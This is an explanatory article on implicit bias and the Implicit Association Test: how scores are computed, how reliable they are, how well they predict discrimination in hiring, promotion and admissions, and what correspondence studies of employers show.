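# Implicit bias as a model of discrimination in hiring, promotion and admissions, and what it implies for selection algorithms

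## What is implicit bias and how is it measured?

Implicit bias is an unintended tendency to judge members of a group more or less favourably. It may differ from the views a person states when asked. Social psychologists, most of them American, developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and it has become a standard explanation for why equally able people fare differently when they apply for jobs, promotions and university places. Computer scientists later built mathematical models of selection based on it, and those models are now relevant to debates about software that ranks applicants.

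According to Morehouse and Banaji's *The Science of Implicit Race Bias* (2024), White Americans in the 1980s expressed much less hostility towards Black people in surveys than earlier generations had, yet wide racial gaps remained in employment, housing, education and health care. People might have been hiding their views, or the gaps might have had other causes. The idea of implicit bias grew out of a third possibility, that people were acting on something their stated views left out, and psychologists set out to measure it.

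### Selection in stages

Employers and universities usually select candidates in stages. Someone screens out most of the applications, someone draws up a shortlist from the rest, and a manager or committee makes the final choice. At every stage, the evaluator estimates a candidate's true value, meaning how well he or she would perform if selected, from a CV, some references and perhaps an hour of conversation. This estimate is the candidate's perceived value. Because the evaluator has so little information, perceived value will be too high for some candidates and too low for others, even without bias. Bias is a systematic error in which the evaluator undervalues members of one group (the affected group) relative to everyone else (the comparison group).

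Suppose a firm shortlists three of four applicants whose true values, on a hundred-point scale, are 82, 80, 78 and 75. The evaluator scores three of them correctly but gives the 80 a 74. The second-best candidate therefore ranks fourth, and the interview panel, however fair, never meets her. The same six-point error about a candidate worth 95 would not have changed the shortlist. The firm is unlikely to discover the mistake, because it never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

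This example doesn't explain why the evaluator judged an 80 to be a 74. He may think poorly of the candidate's group and say so when asked, which is explicit bias. The harder case is an evaluator who sincerely reports no such opinion but still marks her down.

### What "implicit" means

The term "implicit" comes from memory research, which found that people who have glanced at a list of words later tend to complete word fragments with words from that list, even when they cannot recall having seen them. In *Implicit Social Cognition*, Greenwald and Banaji (1995) applied the idea to attitudes, defining implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that produce favourable or unfavourable feelings, thoughts or actions towards people and other social objects. Even this founding definition includes experiences that people are aware of,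 provided they are unaware of their influence. Greenwald and Banaji give the example of a student who knows she got a high mark in a course but does not suspect that the mark affects her evaluation of the teaching.

Much of Greenwald and Banaji's evidence came from older experiments on judgement. In one, male students thought better of an essay when a photograph showed that its female author was attractive. In another, viewers saw a teacher act either warmly or coldly. Those who saw him act coldly disliked his accent and mannerisms and believed that these had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike the accent and mannerisms. In a third, people interviewed by telephone rated their lives more highly on sunny days, but the effect vanished if the interviewer first asked them to describe the weather. Greenwald and Banaji put particular weight on this last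 pattern, in which an influence fades once the person notices it. They expected such influences in hiring, educational admissions and personnel evaluations.

Researchers have since disagreed about what "implicit" should mean. The public came to understand it as "unconscious", and for many years Project Implicit, the nonprofit that runs the best-known online tests, defined implicit attitudes as those people are "unwilling or unable to report". Ratliff and Smith (2024) reject "unconscious" in *The Implicit Association Test*, although both have held positions at Project Implicit. They observe that people can partly predict their own test scores, and that no existing measure can show that its effects lie wholly outside awareness. They prefer "automatic", meaning that the person does not intend the process to start and may be unable to override it once it has.

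A more minimal view is that "implicit" describes only the method, because the researcher infers an attitude from performance instead of asking about it. Cummins and Hussey (2026), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, come close to this view. Tests called implicit correlate weakly with one another at best, and Cummins and Hussey suspect that the label covers several different things. The psychologist Jan De Houwer, whose position Ratliff and Smith describe, would drop the hidden attitude and speak of implicitly biased behaviour, meaning behaviour that group cues influence without the person intending it. Under this definition, a hiring decision can be an instance of implicit bias even if nobody has taken a psychological test.

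The choice of definition has practical consequences. If implicit bias is unconscious, a recruiter cannot correct it through introspection. If it is automatic, she might know all about it and still act on it at the end of a long day. If "implicit" describes only the method of measurement, a score alone does not justify any conclusion about her mind. De Houwer's definition is useful for studying selection because it focuses on behavior, and candidates are harmed by the decisions recruiters make. But most of the research and most of the controversy concern scores on one particular test.

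### The Implicit Association Test

In 1995 Greenwald and Banaji wrote that existing technology could not measure how individuals differ in implicit cognition. Three years later Greenwald, with Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz, published the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. It rests on the assumption that people sort faster when they already associate the two categories that share a response key. Visitors to Project Implicit's website had completed more than forty million IATs by late 2023. Computer scientists have also adapted the idea of pairing categories to language models.

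Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, set out the standard sequence of seven blocks. With faces and words for a race IAT, it looks like this:

| Block | Trials | Left key | Right key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | Pleasant words, White faces | Unpleasant words, Black faces |
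| 4 | 40 | Pleasant words, White faces | Unpleasant words, Black faces |
| 5 | 20 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 | 20 | Pleasant words, Black faces | Unpleasant words, White faces |
| 7 | 40 | Pleasant words, Black faces | Unpleasant words, White faces |

In blocks 1, 2 and 5, participants learn which keys to press. Researchers measure bias by comparing responses in blocks 3 and 4 with those in blocks 6 and 7. They call the pairing in blocks 3 and 4 compatible, because it matches the prevailing prejudice, and the pairing in blocks 6 and 7 incompatible. Half of the participants get the pairings in the opposite order, because whichever comes first tends to look easier.

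The result is a D-score. Take someone who averages 700 milliseconds per response in block 4 and 850 in block 7, and whose response times across the two blocks have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 300:

D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

The full procedure repeats this calculation for blocks 3 and 6 and averages the two results, so if these shorter blocks gave 0.4, the final score would be 0.45. Scores run from −2 to 2. Project Implicit long described scores from 0.15 as a slight bias, from 0.35 as moderate and from 0.65 as strong, so by those labels this person would have a moderate bias in favour of White people.

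Dividing by the person's own spread is meant to correct for slow responses. Someone who takes 50% longer to respond, averaging 1,050 and 1,275 milliseconds with a spread of 450, has a raw gap of 225 milliseconds instead of 150, but the same D of 0.5. Under the older scoring methods that Greenwald and colleagues examined, slower people tended to get more extreme scores, with average correlations between .16 and .30. For the best versions of D, the correlation was close to zero.

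They also preferred D because it agreed better with what people said about themselves, raising the average correlation with self-reports from about .35 under the original method to about .43. This is an odd reason to prefer a scoring method for a test meant to measure what self-reports miss. Their defence is that both measures draw partly on the same associations, so a more precise score should raise the correlation, just as a finer ruler would raise the correlation between height and weight. That is reasonable, but anything else that affects both sorting speed and self-reports would raise the correlation too, so choosing a method this way also favours methods that pick up those other influences.

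Morehouse and Banaji report race IAT results for 3.3 million American respondents between 2007 and 2020. Of these, 65 percent had scores favouring White people and 19 percent showed little or no preference. When asked directly, only 29 percent stated a preference for White people and 60 percent said they liked both groups equally. The two measures correlate loosely, at about .30, with people who report more bias tending to score higher on the IAT. Ratliff and Smith report pro-White scores for 73 percent of White participants and 41 percent of Black participants. The respondents were visitors to a website, not a random sample of Americans.

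### How precise is one person's score?

The IAT can give the same person quite different scores on different days, though its average across a large group may still be accurate. *Improving the reliability and validity of the IAT with a dynamic model* (Kvam, Irving and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses data from people who took the same test twice, one to two months apart. In the original analysis, the D-scores from the two sittings correlated at .44 for race and .63 for a test of introversion against extraversion. On the usual assumptions, a correlation of .44 means that less than half of the variation between people on a given day reflects stable differences between them.

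The standard error of measurement, SD × √(1 − r), converts a retest correlation r into a margin of error for one person's score, where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. If D-scores have an SD of 0.4 (a round number for illustration) and r is .44, the standard error is 0.30. The 95 percent interval around a score of 0.5 then runs from about −0.09 to 1.09, which includes both no bias and strong bias.

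Cummins and Hussey instead used a large Project Implicit dataset in which 6,902 people had completed an IAT on race, politics or self-esteem. They resampled each person's trials 2,000 times to see how much the score would vary. On the race test, a D of 0.35, the old threshold for "moderate" bias, had an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. For a D of zero, once reported to visitors as little or no bias, the interval ran from −0.38 to 0.38. These intervals are narrower than those from the retest formula, probably because resampling trials from a single sitting cannot pick up changes from one day to the next. The IAT was still the most precise of the six implicit measures they compared. Project Implicit has since changed its feedback, which Cummins and Hussey welcome.

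Averages over thousands of people mostly avoid this problem because random errors cancel. Percentages are less reliable because they depend on which side of a cutoff each person falls. The 65 percent figure counts everyone who scores above 0.15, but the interval for an individual with that score runs from −0.21 to 0.51, so many people could fall on either side if they took the test again. Some researchers think the contrast between unstable individual scores and steady averages is a clue to what the IAT measures. In the "bias of crowds" model, which Ratliff and Smith discuss, a score reflects what a person's surroundings bring most easily to mind at that moment, and the IAT is a better measure of places than of people.

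Kvam and colleagues blame the scoring instead. D is the difference between two noisy averages, so it contains the measurement error in both, and it makes little use of incorrect responses. They replaced it with a model in which evidence for one key or the other builds up at some rate until it crosses a threshold and the person presses that key. A separate parameter represents how closely the person links the groups with good and bad. They estimate it from all the blocks at once, without subtracting one condition from another.

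Their abstract puts the retest reliability of the model's parameters at around .80 to .90, on a par with good questionnaires, and attributes the IAT's unreliability almost entirely to how researchers analyse the data. But in the detailed results, the association parameter, the one closest to what people mean by implicit bias, reached only .77 on the introversion test and .56 on the race test. Both figures are higher than those for D, but the comparison is not quite like for like, because the figure for D is a plain correlation between two scores, while the model estimates both sittings jointly and tries to remove measurement noise. The scoring method is therefore probably part of the problem, but for race it does not look like most of it.

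What did reach .86 on the race test was the threshold, that is, how much evidence people wanted before they pressed a key.

### Response caution

LaFollette, Rubez, Demaree and colleagues (2026) followed up this possibility on a much larger scale in *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They used existing data from 115,601 people across 39 topics, ranging from race and age to economic policy. They fitted a racing diffusion model, in which evidence for each key accumulates separately and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. This lets them separate two reasons for slow responses. One is ease of decision, the rate at which evidence builds up, which is the explanation used in the traditional account of the IAT. The other is response caution, the amount of evidence a person requires, which reflects a willingness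 to give up speed for accuracy.

The worked example above shows why D cannot distinguish slower evidence from a higher threshold for responding. Suppose seeing the stimulus and moving the finger take 300 milliseconds, and in the compatible block a person needs 100 units of evidence, which arrive at 0.25 units per millisecond. Gathering the evidence takes 400 milliseconds, so the response takes 700. In the incompatible block, one person still needs 100 units, but they arrive at only 0.18 per millisecond, so the response takes about 850 milliseconds. A second person gets evidence as fast as before but waits for 137.5 units, and also takes 850. With the same spread, both have a D of 0.5. But the first person will make more errors and the second fewer, which is why the model uses accuracy as well as speed.

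LaFollette and colleagues found that caution explained a significant share of the variance in D-scores beyond that explained by ease of decision. Caution was also the best predictor of the biases people reported openly. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, a general-audience account of the research, the researchers say that the study does not invalidate the IAT. The study does give reason to doubt that a D-score simply measures the strength of an association in memory. It also makes the old case for D look weaker. That scoring method was picked partly for its agreement with self-reports, and if caution goes with self-reported bias, some of that agreement may come from caution.

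General caution has little effect on D, because someone who is careful about everything slows down on both pairings, and most of that slowing drops out of the difference. D rises if people are more careful when Black faces share a key with pleasant words than when White faces do. Chicago Booth describes extra caution on incompatible pairings as making people "appear more biased than they actually are", but that caution is itself a response to racial group. It might come from worry about looking prejudiced, or from noticing that the incompatible block is harder, in which case an association could still be the ultimate cause. Such caution is hard to dismiss as noise. Kvam and colleagues found, on a sexuality IAT, that people who set higher thresholds in the incompatible block reported less contact with gay people and less personal motivation to avoid prejudice. On the race test, the link with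 contact was weaker and the link with motivation was absent.

The finding most weakens the claim that the IAT isolates an automatic process, since people can adjust their caution at least partly on purpose. It is less of a problem for De Houwer's notion of implicitly biased behaviour, though deliberate caution would count against that too. The study leaves open whether scores predict discrimination, because the participants were sorting words and pictures, not choosing between candidates.

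Some organisations use the IAT in personnel evaluations and hiring discussions, according to Chicago Booth, even though Project Implicit says the test should not be used for diagnosis. The test's precision figures alone justify this warning. If an employer removed interviewers from a panel for scoring above 0.35, those just above the cutoff would be removed for scores that can barely be distinguished from zero.

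## Do implicit bias scores predict discrimination?

IAT scores that are too noisy to disqualify one interviewer might still help predict how interviewers behave in general. To test this, psychologists give people an IAT, record how they treat members of two groups (in a mock hiring task or a conversation with a stranger, for example), and calculate the correlation between their scores and their behaviour. A correlation of 0 means that scores don't help predict behaviour, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. Three teams have published meta-analyses, which average the results of these studies and give more weight to the precise ones. The average correlation has fallen with each new meta-analysis, from .27 to .14 to about .10.

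### Three meta-analyses

Greenwald and colleagues published the first meta-analysis in 2009, covering 122 research reports and about 14,900 people. IAT scores had an average correlation of .274 with the outcomes studied. Self-reports had a higher one, .361, but the outcomes included consumer choices and political preferences, where people have little reason to hide their opinions. In the 32 samples on behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT had the higher correlation, at .236 against .117 for self-reports. This became one of the best arguments for the test, because it seemed to predict behaviour better than direct questions where people might not answer candidly.

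*Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell, Blanton and colleagues, 2013) kept only the studies of race and ethnicity, added newer ones and found an average correlation of .14. Self-reports averaged .12, so neither method predicted much. The IAT's one high correlation was .42, with brain activity, which is not a form of discrimination. Its correlation with every other type of outcome was .19 or lower. The lowest, .07, was with small unplanned behaviours, where many theorists had expected the IAT to do well because they thought implicit bias shows more in an interviewer's manner than in the final decision.

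Why did two reviews of overlapping studies disagree? Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, traced most of the difference to the choice of outcomes. The 2009 review counted a correlation only if theory, or the original researchers, gave a reason to expect one. The 2013 review counted any outcome that arguably measured discrimination. They broke the data down like this:

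| Correlations | Number | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical in both reviews | 100 | .259 |
| Only in the 2013 review | 103 | .096 |
| Only in the 2013 review, and outside the 2009 rules | 52 | .025 |
| All in the 2013 review | 293 | .132 |
| Black–White race results in the 2013 review, under the 2009 rules | 131 | .204 |

Many of the disputed correlations are between race IAT scores and how people treated White people alone. These 33 correlations averaged about zero, so leaving them out makes the test look more predictive. The race IAT compares feelings about two groups, so a high scorer might well discriminate by being generous to White candidates, and Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that researchers had "no strong theoretical basis" for expecting no correlation with treatment of White people. Still, treatment of one group is a poor measure of discrimination, since it also reflects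 how kind a person is to everyone. In the 2013 review's own race data, IAT scores correlated at .22 with the difference between how someone treated Black and White people. That seems the fairest single figure from this dispute, though its margin of error runs from .10 to .34.

Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, including Greenwald and Banaji, then assembled a much larger set of 217 reports and 36,071 people in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), with outcomes involving any social group. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour was .10 in laboratory studies and .09 both online and in real-world settings. After an adjustment for measurement error, the separate contributions to predicting behaviour were .14 for the IAT and .11 for self-reports. Kurdi and colleagues call both figures tentative, because most studies did not report how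 reliable their measures were and the team had to fill in plausible values.

The median sample in the underlying studies was 40 people, enough to reliably detect only correlations of .43 or higher, and they wrote that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken". They found no sign that researchers had withheld disappointing results. Unpublished studies showed slightly larger correlations than published ones.

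Results also varied widely with method. Thirteen correlations averaged .37. They came from studies that set out to test the link, used a standard IAT, compared the treatment of two groups and matched the test closely to the behaviour. Six correlations from studies that scored low on these features averaged .02. Defenders can reasonably say that the better-designed studies show what the test can do, but thirteen correlations is not many, and researchers who set out to test the link also have more reason to favour analyses that show it. Kurdi and colleagues found that the correlations did not depend on how much control people had over the behaviour, so their data also give little support to the idea that implicit bias matters mainly for spontaneous acts.

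Measurement error makes all of these figures smaller than the underlying relationship. The usual formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the behaviour measure)

If both reliabilities are .5, which is about right for the IAT and too high for some laboratory tasks, the observed correlation is half the true one, so an observed .14 would imply a true correlation of .28. Correcting for unreliability is legitimate for a scientist who wants to know whether associations and behaviour are related, but an employer has only the uncorrected scores.

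### What a correlation of .10 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, which is 1 percent for .10 and about 7.5 percent for .274. If IAT scores were unrelated to discrimination, 50 of every 100 recruiters who score above the median on the IAT would also be above the median in how much they discriminate. With bell-shaped distributions, the number is 53 for a correlation of .10 and 59 for .274.

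A correlation also doesn't show which group people favour on average. In experiments by Jordan Axt and colleagues, participants accepted or rejected fictional applicants and were, on average, more lenient towards Black ones. *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) reanalyses those experiments on Replication Index, the blog of Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the IAT. It reports that educators favoured Black applicants slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations. Participants with more pro-White attitudes, as estimated from a short IAT and a direct question together, favoured them less. Attitudes therefore did predict decisions, but someone who saw only the correlation would have wrongly guessed that Black applicants were at a disadvantage.

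In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, Blanton, Jaccard, Klick and colleagues (2009) reanalysed McConnell and Leibold's study, one of the first to make the IAT look like a predictor of discrimination, and found that behaviour tended to favour Black people. They also reanalysed Ziegert and Hanges's experiment on employment discrimination. In both cases, adding IAT scores reduced prediction errors very little, and the results depended on outliers and on the choice of statistical model.

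### The 2026 collaboration

After years of argument over old studies, defenders and critics ran a new one together. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, call it an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree settle on a design before they see the results. The collaborators included Axt, who had worked on the 2018 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had written the 2013 critique.

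The researchers tested 2,114 White Americans, about fifty times the median sample size in the older literature. Participants completed four indirect measures: the standard IAT, a version with Black faces only, and two tasks that flash a face and record how it affects responses to whatever comes next. They also answered direct questions about their racial attitudes and did several laboratory tasks that measure discrimination, such as deciding how far to trust a partner with money. The researchers then fitted structural equation models, which treat each task as a noisy measure of an underlying quantity and estimate how those quantities relate to one another.

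Self-reports explained about 45 percent of the variance in discrimination, and indirect measures explained about 2.5 percent beyond that. Both figures are for the tendency that the behaviour tasks share, after removing measurement error, not for behaviour on any single task. Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* quotes the paper's raw correlations between the race IAT and the four behaviour tasks, which were only .03, .14, .05 and .11.

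The 45 percent is far higher than in the older reviews, where self-reports correlated with behaviour at about .12, or 1.4 percent of the variance. Removing measurement error probably explains much of the increase, because the behaviour tasks were unreliable. Better questions may explain some of the rest. Oswald and colleagues had complained in 2013 that most studies paired specific behaviours with vague questions about groups in general, which made self-reports less likely to predict behaviour. If so, the IAT's earlier advantage over self-reports on race was partly due to poor self-report questions.

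Axt and colleagues say their results allow an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. On the optimistic reading, the association is real. It held up across many ways of analysing the data, it goes beyond what people report about themselves, and it appeared in a study that sceptics helped to design. There was also some evidence that indirect measures predicted better among people with weaker executive function (roughly, the ability to override an impulse) and less motivation to control prejudice, as a theory of automatic bias would predict.

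Pessimists can point out that asking people directly predicted discrimination about eighteen times as well as the test did. The test was supposed to reveal what people could not or would not say, but in this sample their direct answers accounted for most of the predictable variation in discrimination. This makes it harder to maintain that discrimination comes mainly from well-meaning people with hidden associations.

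Schimmack thinks that even the 2.5 percent is doubtful. In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), a Replication Index post written when an early version of the paper was available, he argues that the model misclassifies similarity of method as a hidden attitude. The two IATs use nearly the same procedure, so they would agree to some extent whatever they measured. Response caution, for example, would affect both if it affects D-scores. The published model assumes that the two tests share nothing except implicit attitudes, and it estimates the correlation between implicit and explicit attitudes at .41. When Schimmack dropped that assumption and treated the IAT as no more valid than one of the other indirect tasks, the correlation rose to .74, with a range of .56 to .92. By that estimate, implicit attitudes are mostly the attitudes that people report, but the range excludes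 1, so his model still allows for some difference between them.

These were laboratory tasks with no boss, no applicant and no need to justify a choice. A recruiter has to explain her shortlist, which might restrain bias. She may also be less frank about race than an anonymous volunteer, which would make self-reports less useful. All the collaborators agreed that researchers should turn to organisations where people are accountable for their decisions.

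### Recruiters, managers and committees

Few studies have linked IAT scores to real selection. In *Automatic Associations and Discrimination in Hiring* (2010), the economist Dan-Olof Rooth sent matched applications to Swedish employers under Swedish-sounding and Arab-Muslim-sounding names, and months later invited the recruiters to take IATs. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek report that in his two experiments, applicants with Arab-Muslim-sounding names got callbacks at 67 and 59 percent of the rate for applicants with Swedish-sounding names. They express these gaps as correlations of .113 and .181 between an applicant's name and getting a callback. These correlations are easy to misread as the predictive power of the IAT.

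Rooth found that recruiters whose implicit bias scores showed at least a moderate negative association with Arab-Muslim men were about five percentage points less likely to invite an applicant with an Arab-Muslim name to an interview. That difference is meaningful because callback rates in these experiments are usually low. In 2011, Agerström and Rooth studied 153 hiring managers, using applications that differed in the applicant's weight. Managers with stronger negative implicit associations about obese people invited fewer obese applicants, and the managers' stated preferences did not reliably predict their decisions.

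These are the best results for the view that implicit bias matters in hiring, but they conflict with the 2026 collaboration, in which self-reports did far better. They also have weaknesses. Many recruiters declined to take the test, and those who agreed may differ from the rest. Recruiters took the test after the hiring decisions had been made. Their associations may also correlate with other features of the firm, such as its customers or existing staff, that independently affect callbacks.

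Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, used a stronger design but measured a different outcome. They studied new cashiers in a French supermarket chain, where the rota assigned each cashier to different managers almost at random. The managers took an IAT. On days with a more biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, left earlier, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Majority cashiers showed no such pattern. Differences in ability between cashiers cannot explain this, because they compared each cashier with herself on other days.

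Minority cashiers seem to have put in less effort under biased managers because those managers interacted with them less, not because of open hostility. On average, minority cashiers performed at the 53rd percentile, about as well as other cashiers, but Glover and colleagues estimate that they would have reached the 79th had they worked only with unbiased managers. The study did not examine selection decisions, but it bears on them because a firm that later promoted cashiers on scanning speed would be using a record that biased managers had already lowered, even if the promotion decision itself was impartial. The rota determined which managers the cashiers worked with but not which managers were biased, so some other trait of managers with high bias scores could be responsible.

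The main evidence on promotion comes from *Committees with Implicit Biases Promote Fewer Women When They Do Not Believe Gender Bias Exists* (Régner, Thinus-Blanc, Netter and colleagues, 2019), which followed 40 committees at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, through two annual rounds of promotion to senior research posts. The 414 members took an IAT on how strongly they associated science with men, and answered questions about whether women face external barriers such as discrimination. In the second year, committees with stronger associations promoted fewer women, but only if their members tended to doubt that such barriers existed. In the first year, when the committees had just heard about the study, IAT scores did not predict how many women were promoted, whatever the members believed about barriers.

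Régner and colleagues suggest that committees which believe in the problem guard against it, and that in the first year the study itself made every committee vigilant. This is plausible and fits the idea that implicit bias has less influence when people notice it. But the result appeared in only one of the two years, and only in some of the forty committees. Another team would need to replicate the pattern before it could support much.

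*Implicit Racial Bias in Medical School Admissions* (Capers, Clinchot, McDougle and Greenwald, 2017) is often cited as evidence of bias in admissions. All 140 members of the admissions committee at Ohio State University's medical school took a race IAT before the 2012–13 cycle. Every subgroup showed a pro-White preference on average, with the largest among men and faculty. But the study did not link scores to votes, so it cannot show whether members with higher scores rated Black applicants lower. In a survey afterwards, 48 percent of respondents said they had been conscious of their results when interviewing, and 21 percent said that knowing them had affected their decisions. The next class was the most diverse in the school's history up to then, but without a comparison group, the study cannot show whether the exercise contributed.

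### Does changing scores change behaviour?

If the associations behind an IAT score cause discrimination, weakening them should reduce it. *A Meta-Analysis of Change in Implicit Bias* (Forscher, Lai, Axt and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies, with 87,418 participants, of procedures meant to change scores on implicit measures. Many procedures changed the scores, though usually by less than 0.3 standard deviations. Changes in behaviour were trivial, and the changes in scores did not account for them.

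Implicit bias could still affect behaviour despite this finding, which critics often treat as proof that it does not. Suppose that the whole .10 correlation is causal. Then shifting scores by 0.3 standard deviations should shift behaviour by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this effect, an experiment would need about 17,000 people in each of two groups, and few experiments in this literature have come close to that size. The finding casts much more doubt on the hope that employers can reduce discrimination by reducing scores, because the gain would be tiny even if the whole correlation were causal.

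*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, by Lai, Axt, Nosek and colleagues, tested nine interventions on 6,321 people. All nine lowered implicit bias scores immediately, but none had a detectable effect after a delay of between several hours and several days.

Besides trying to shift associations, workplace training usually teaches people about bias and suggests ways to keep it out of decisions, so it could change behaviour without changing anyone's score. In *The Mixed Effects of Online Diversity Training*, Chang, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 3,016 employees of a global company. Some took an hour of online training on bias and stereotypes, others took a course on an unrelated topic, and the researchers tracked workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. Among groups that had started out less supportive of women, attitudes improved but behaviour did not. Behaviour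 changed only in groups that were already strongly supportive.

A longer programme at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had better results. *A Gender Bias Habit-Breaking Intervention Led to Increased Hiring of Female Faculty in STEMM Departments* (Devine, Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2017) compared hiring in 92 science, engineering and medical departments, about half of which had received a workshop on gender bias as a habit that people can break. Women's share of new hires rose by an estimated 18 percentage points in the trained departments and stayed level in the others, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so the title is slightly too strong. An effect of 18 points would also be very large for a single workshop, so the true figure is probably lower. Still, this was a randomised trial that measured actual hires, and repeating it at other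 universities would be more worthwhile than running another study of implicit bias scores.

### Do small effects add up?

Defenders of the IAT have two main replies to the low correlations. One is that small effects can matter a great deal when they touch many people, or the same people many times. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek make the case with arithmetic. Say that members of the comparison group get through each of a series of hurdles with probability .99, and members of the affected group with probability .98. After k hurdles, the gap between the shares who have passed them all is

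.99ᵏ − .98ᵏ

which is 4.7 percentage points after 5 hurdles and 17.4 after 25. At a single hurdle the difference corresponds to a correlation of only .041.

They also apply the 2013 estimate to policing in New York, where police stopped a larger share of Black residents than of White residents. They calculate that if every officer's IAT score moved from one standard deviation above the mean to one below, the gap between Black and White stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7 percent of all stops. They also cite an aspirin trial that ended early because the drug plainly prevented heart attacks, an effect equivalent to a correlation of .035.

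Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that these exercises rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example applies a correlation from mostly laboratory studies to street stops. It also uses the variation between precincts in place of the variation between individual officers. Most importantly, it assumes that lower scores would change behaviour. Replication Index also makes this last objection, arguing that a measure is not a cause. The aspirin trial assigned the drug at random, so its small correlation reflects a causal effect. Officers' implicit bias was not randomly assigned, so the correlation used in the police example does not establish that bias affects their behaviour.

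The hurdle calculation also uses a different kind of correlation from the meta-analyses. The .041 in that example is the correlation between a person's group and that person's success, while the .10 or .14 in the meta-analyses is the correlation between an evaluator's IAT score and how much that evaluator discriminates. Neither correlation implies the other. If every recruiter marked down Black applicants by the same large amount, discrimination would be severe, but IAT scores would not correlate with it because recruiters would not differ in how much they discriminated. In the experiments with educators, the scores predicted decisions even though the average decision favoured Black applicants. The accumulation argument is right that small average penalties matter in any career with many stages, but the evidence for such penalties has to come from studies of decisions, such as experiments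 that send out matched applications, rather than from IAT correlations.

### Is the bias in the setting?

The other reply accepts that the IAT predicts individual behaviour poorly and argues that researchers should look at people's surroundings instead. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) introduced the model in which IAT scores reflect those surroundings in *The Bias of Crowds*. In this model, a person's scores vary as they move between situations, but group averages stay stable because the situations persist. *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism* uses the same idea to address why racial gaps outlasted open prejudice. If laws, neighbourhoods and institutions repeatedly expose people to certain associations, implicit bias could be a symptom of those conditions.

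Some striking evidence supports the theory. In *Historical Roots of Implicit Bias in Slavery*, Payne, Vuletich and Brown-Iannuzzi (2019) found that White residents of American counties with a larger enslaved population in 1860 have more pro-White IAT scores today. In *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, Vuletich and Payne (2019) reanalyzed data from the nine interventions, which had been tested on students at 18 universities. After the effects wore off, each campus's average returned to its earlier level more than individual students' scores returned to theirs.

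Connor and Evers (2020) offer a duller explanation in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*. Averaging removes noise from any measure, so steady group averages are what one would expect even if bias were a stable trait of individuals that the IAT measures badly. The arithmetic is on their side. Suppose that only 2 percent of the variation in scores lies between counties and the other 98 percent lies within them. If researchers average 1,000 residents per county and then repeat the exercise with 1,000 others, the two sets of averages will still correlate at

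.02 / (.02 + .98/1,000) ≈ .95

So a high correlation between places is compatible with places mattering very little. It is also hard to tell whether a county shapes its residents' associations or people with similar attitudes tend to live near one another. Today's residents cannot have caused the local extent of slavery in 1860, but it could have affected their test scores through openly held attitudes as easily as through automatic ones.

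If bias is a trait, it matters who sits on an employer's panel. If it belongs to the setting, replacing the panel would achieve little, and the employer should instead change what evaluators see and how they decide. A direct test would compare average scores with hiring records across many workplaces. The closest so far is the study of forty French committees, in which the average score predicted promotions in one of the two years.

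## What else could cause the same gaps?

Discrimination can be widespread even if IAT scores barely predict who discriminates, so many researchers study decisions directly. They usually run correspondence studies, in which they send employers made-up applications that are equally good on average and randomly vary the name to signal race or sex. If one set of names gets fewer replies, employers must be responding to the names. This shows that employers treat applicants unequally, but not why, and implicit bias is only one possible reason.

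### Unequal treatment of equal candidates

In the best-known correspondence study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four applications to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), a reanalysis of three such experiments, reports that the callback rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for Black-sounding names than for White-sounding names. Few applicants got a callback, so this small gap meant 50 percent more callbacks for White-sounding names, the figure that *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) and many other works quote.

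Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran a much larger experiment for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. These employers contacted 24 percent of applicants, about three times the earlier rate, so the gap was only 9 percent of the Black contact rate. Percentage-point gaps are easier to compare across studies than ratios, because the same gap produces a larger ratio when callbacks are rare.

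The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminators, expecting about one of those labels to be wrong. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. Industry explained about half of the differences between firms, while geography explained little. Average IAT scores differ between counties, so this fits poorly with the theory that implicit bias is a property of places. It fits better with a version in which the relevant setting is the company and how it recruits. Firms that handled callbacks centrally had much smaller gaps.

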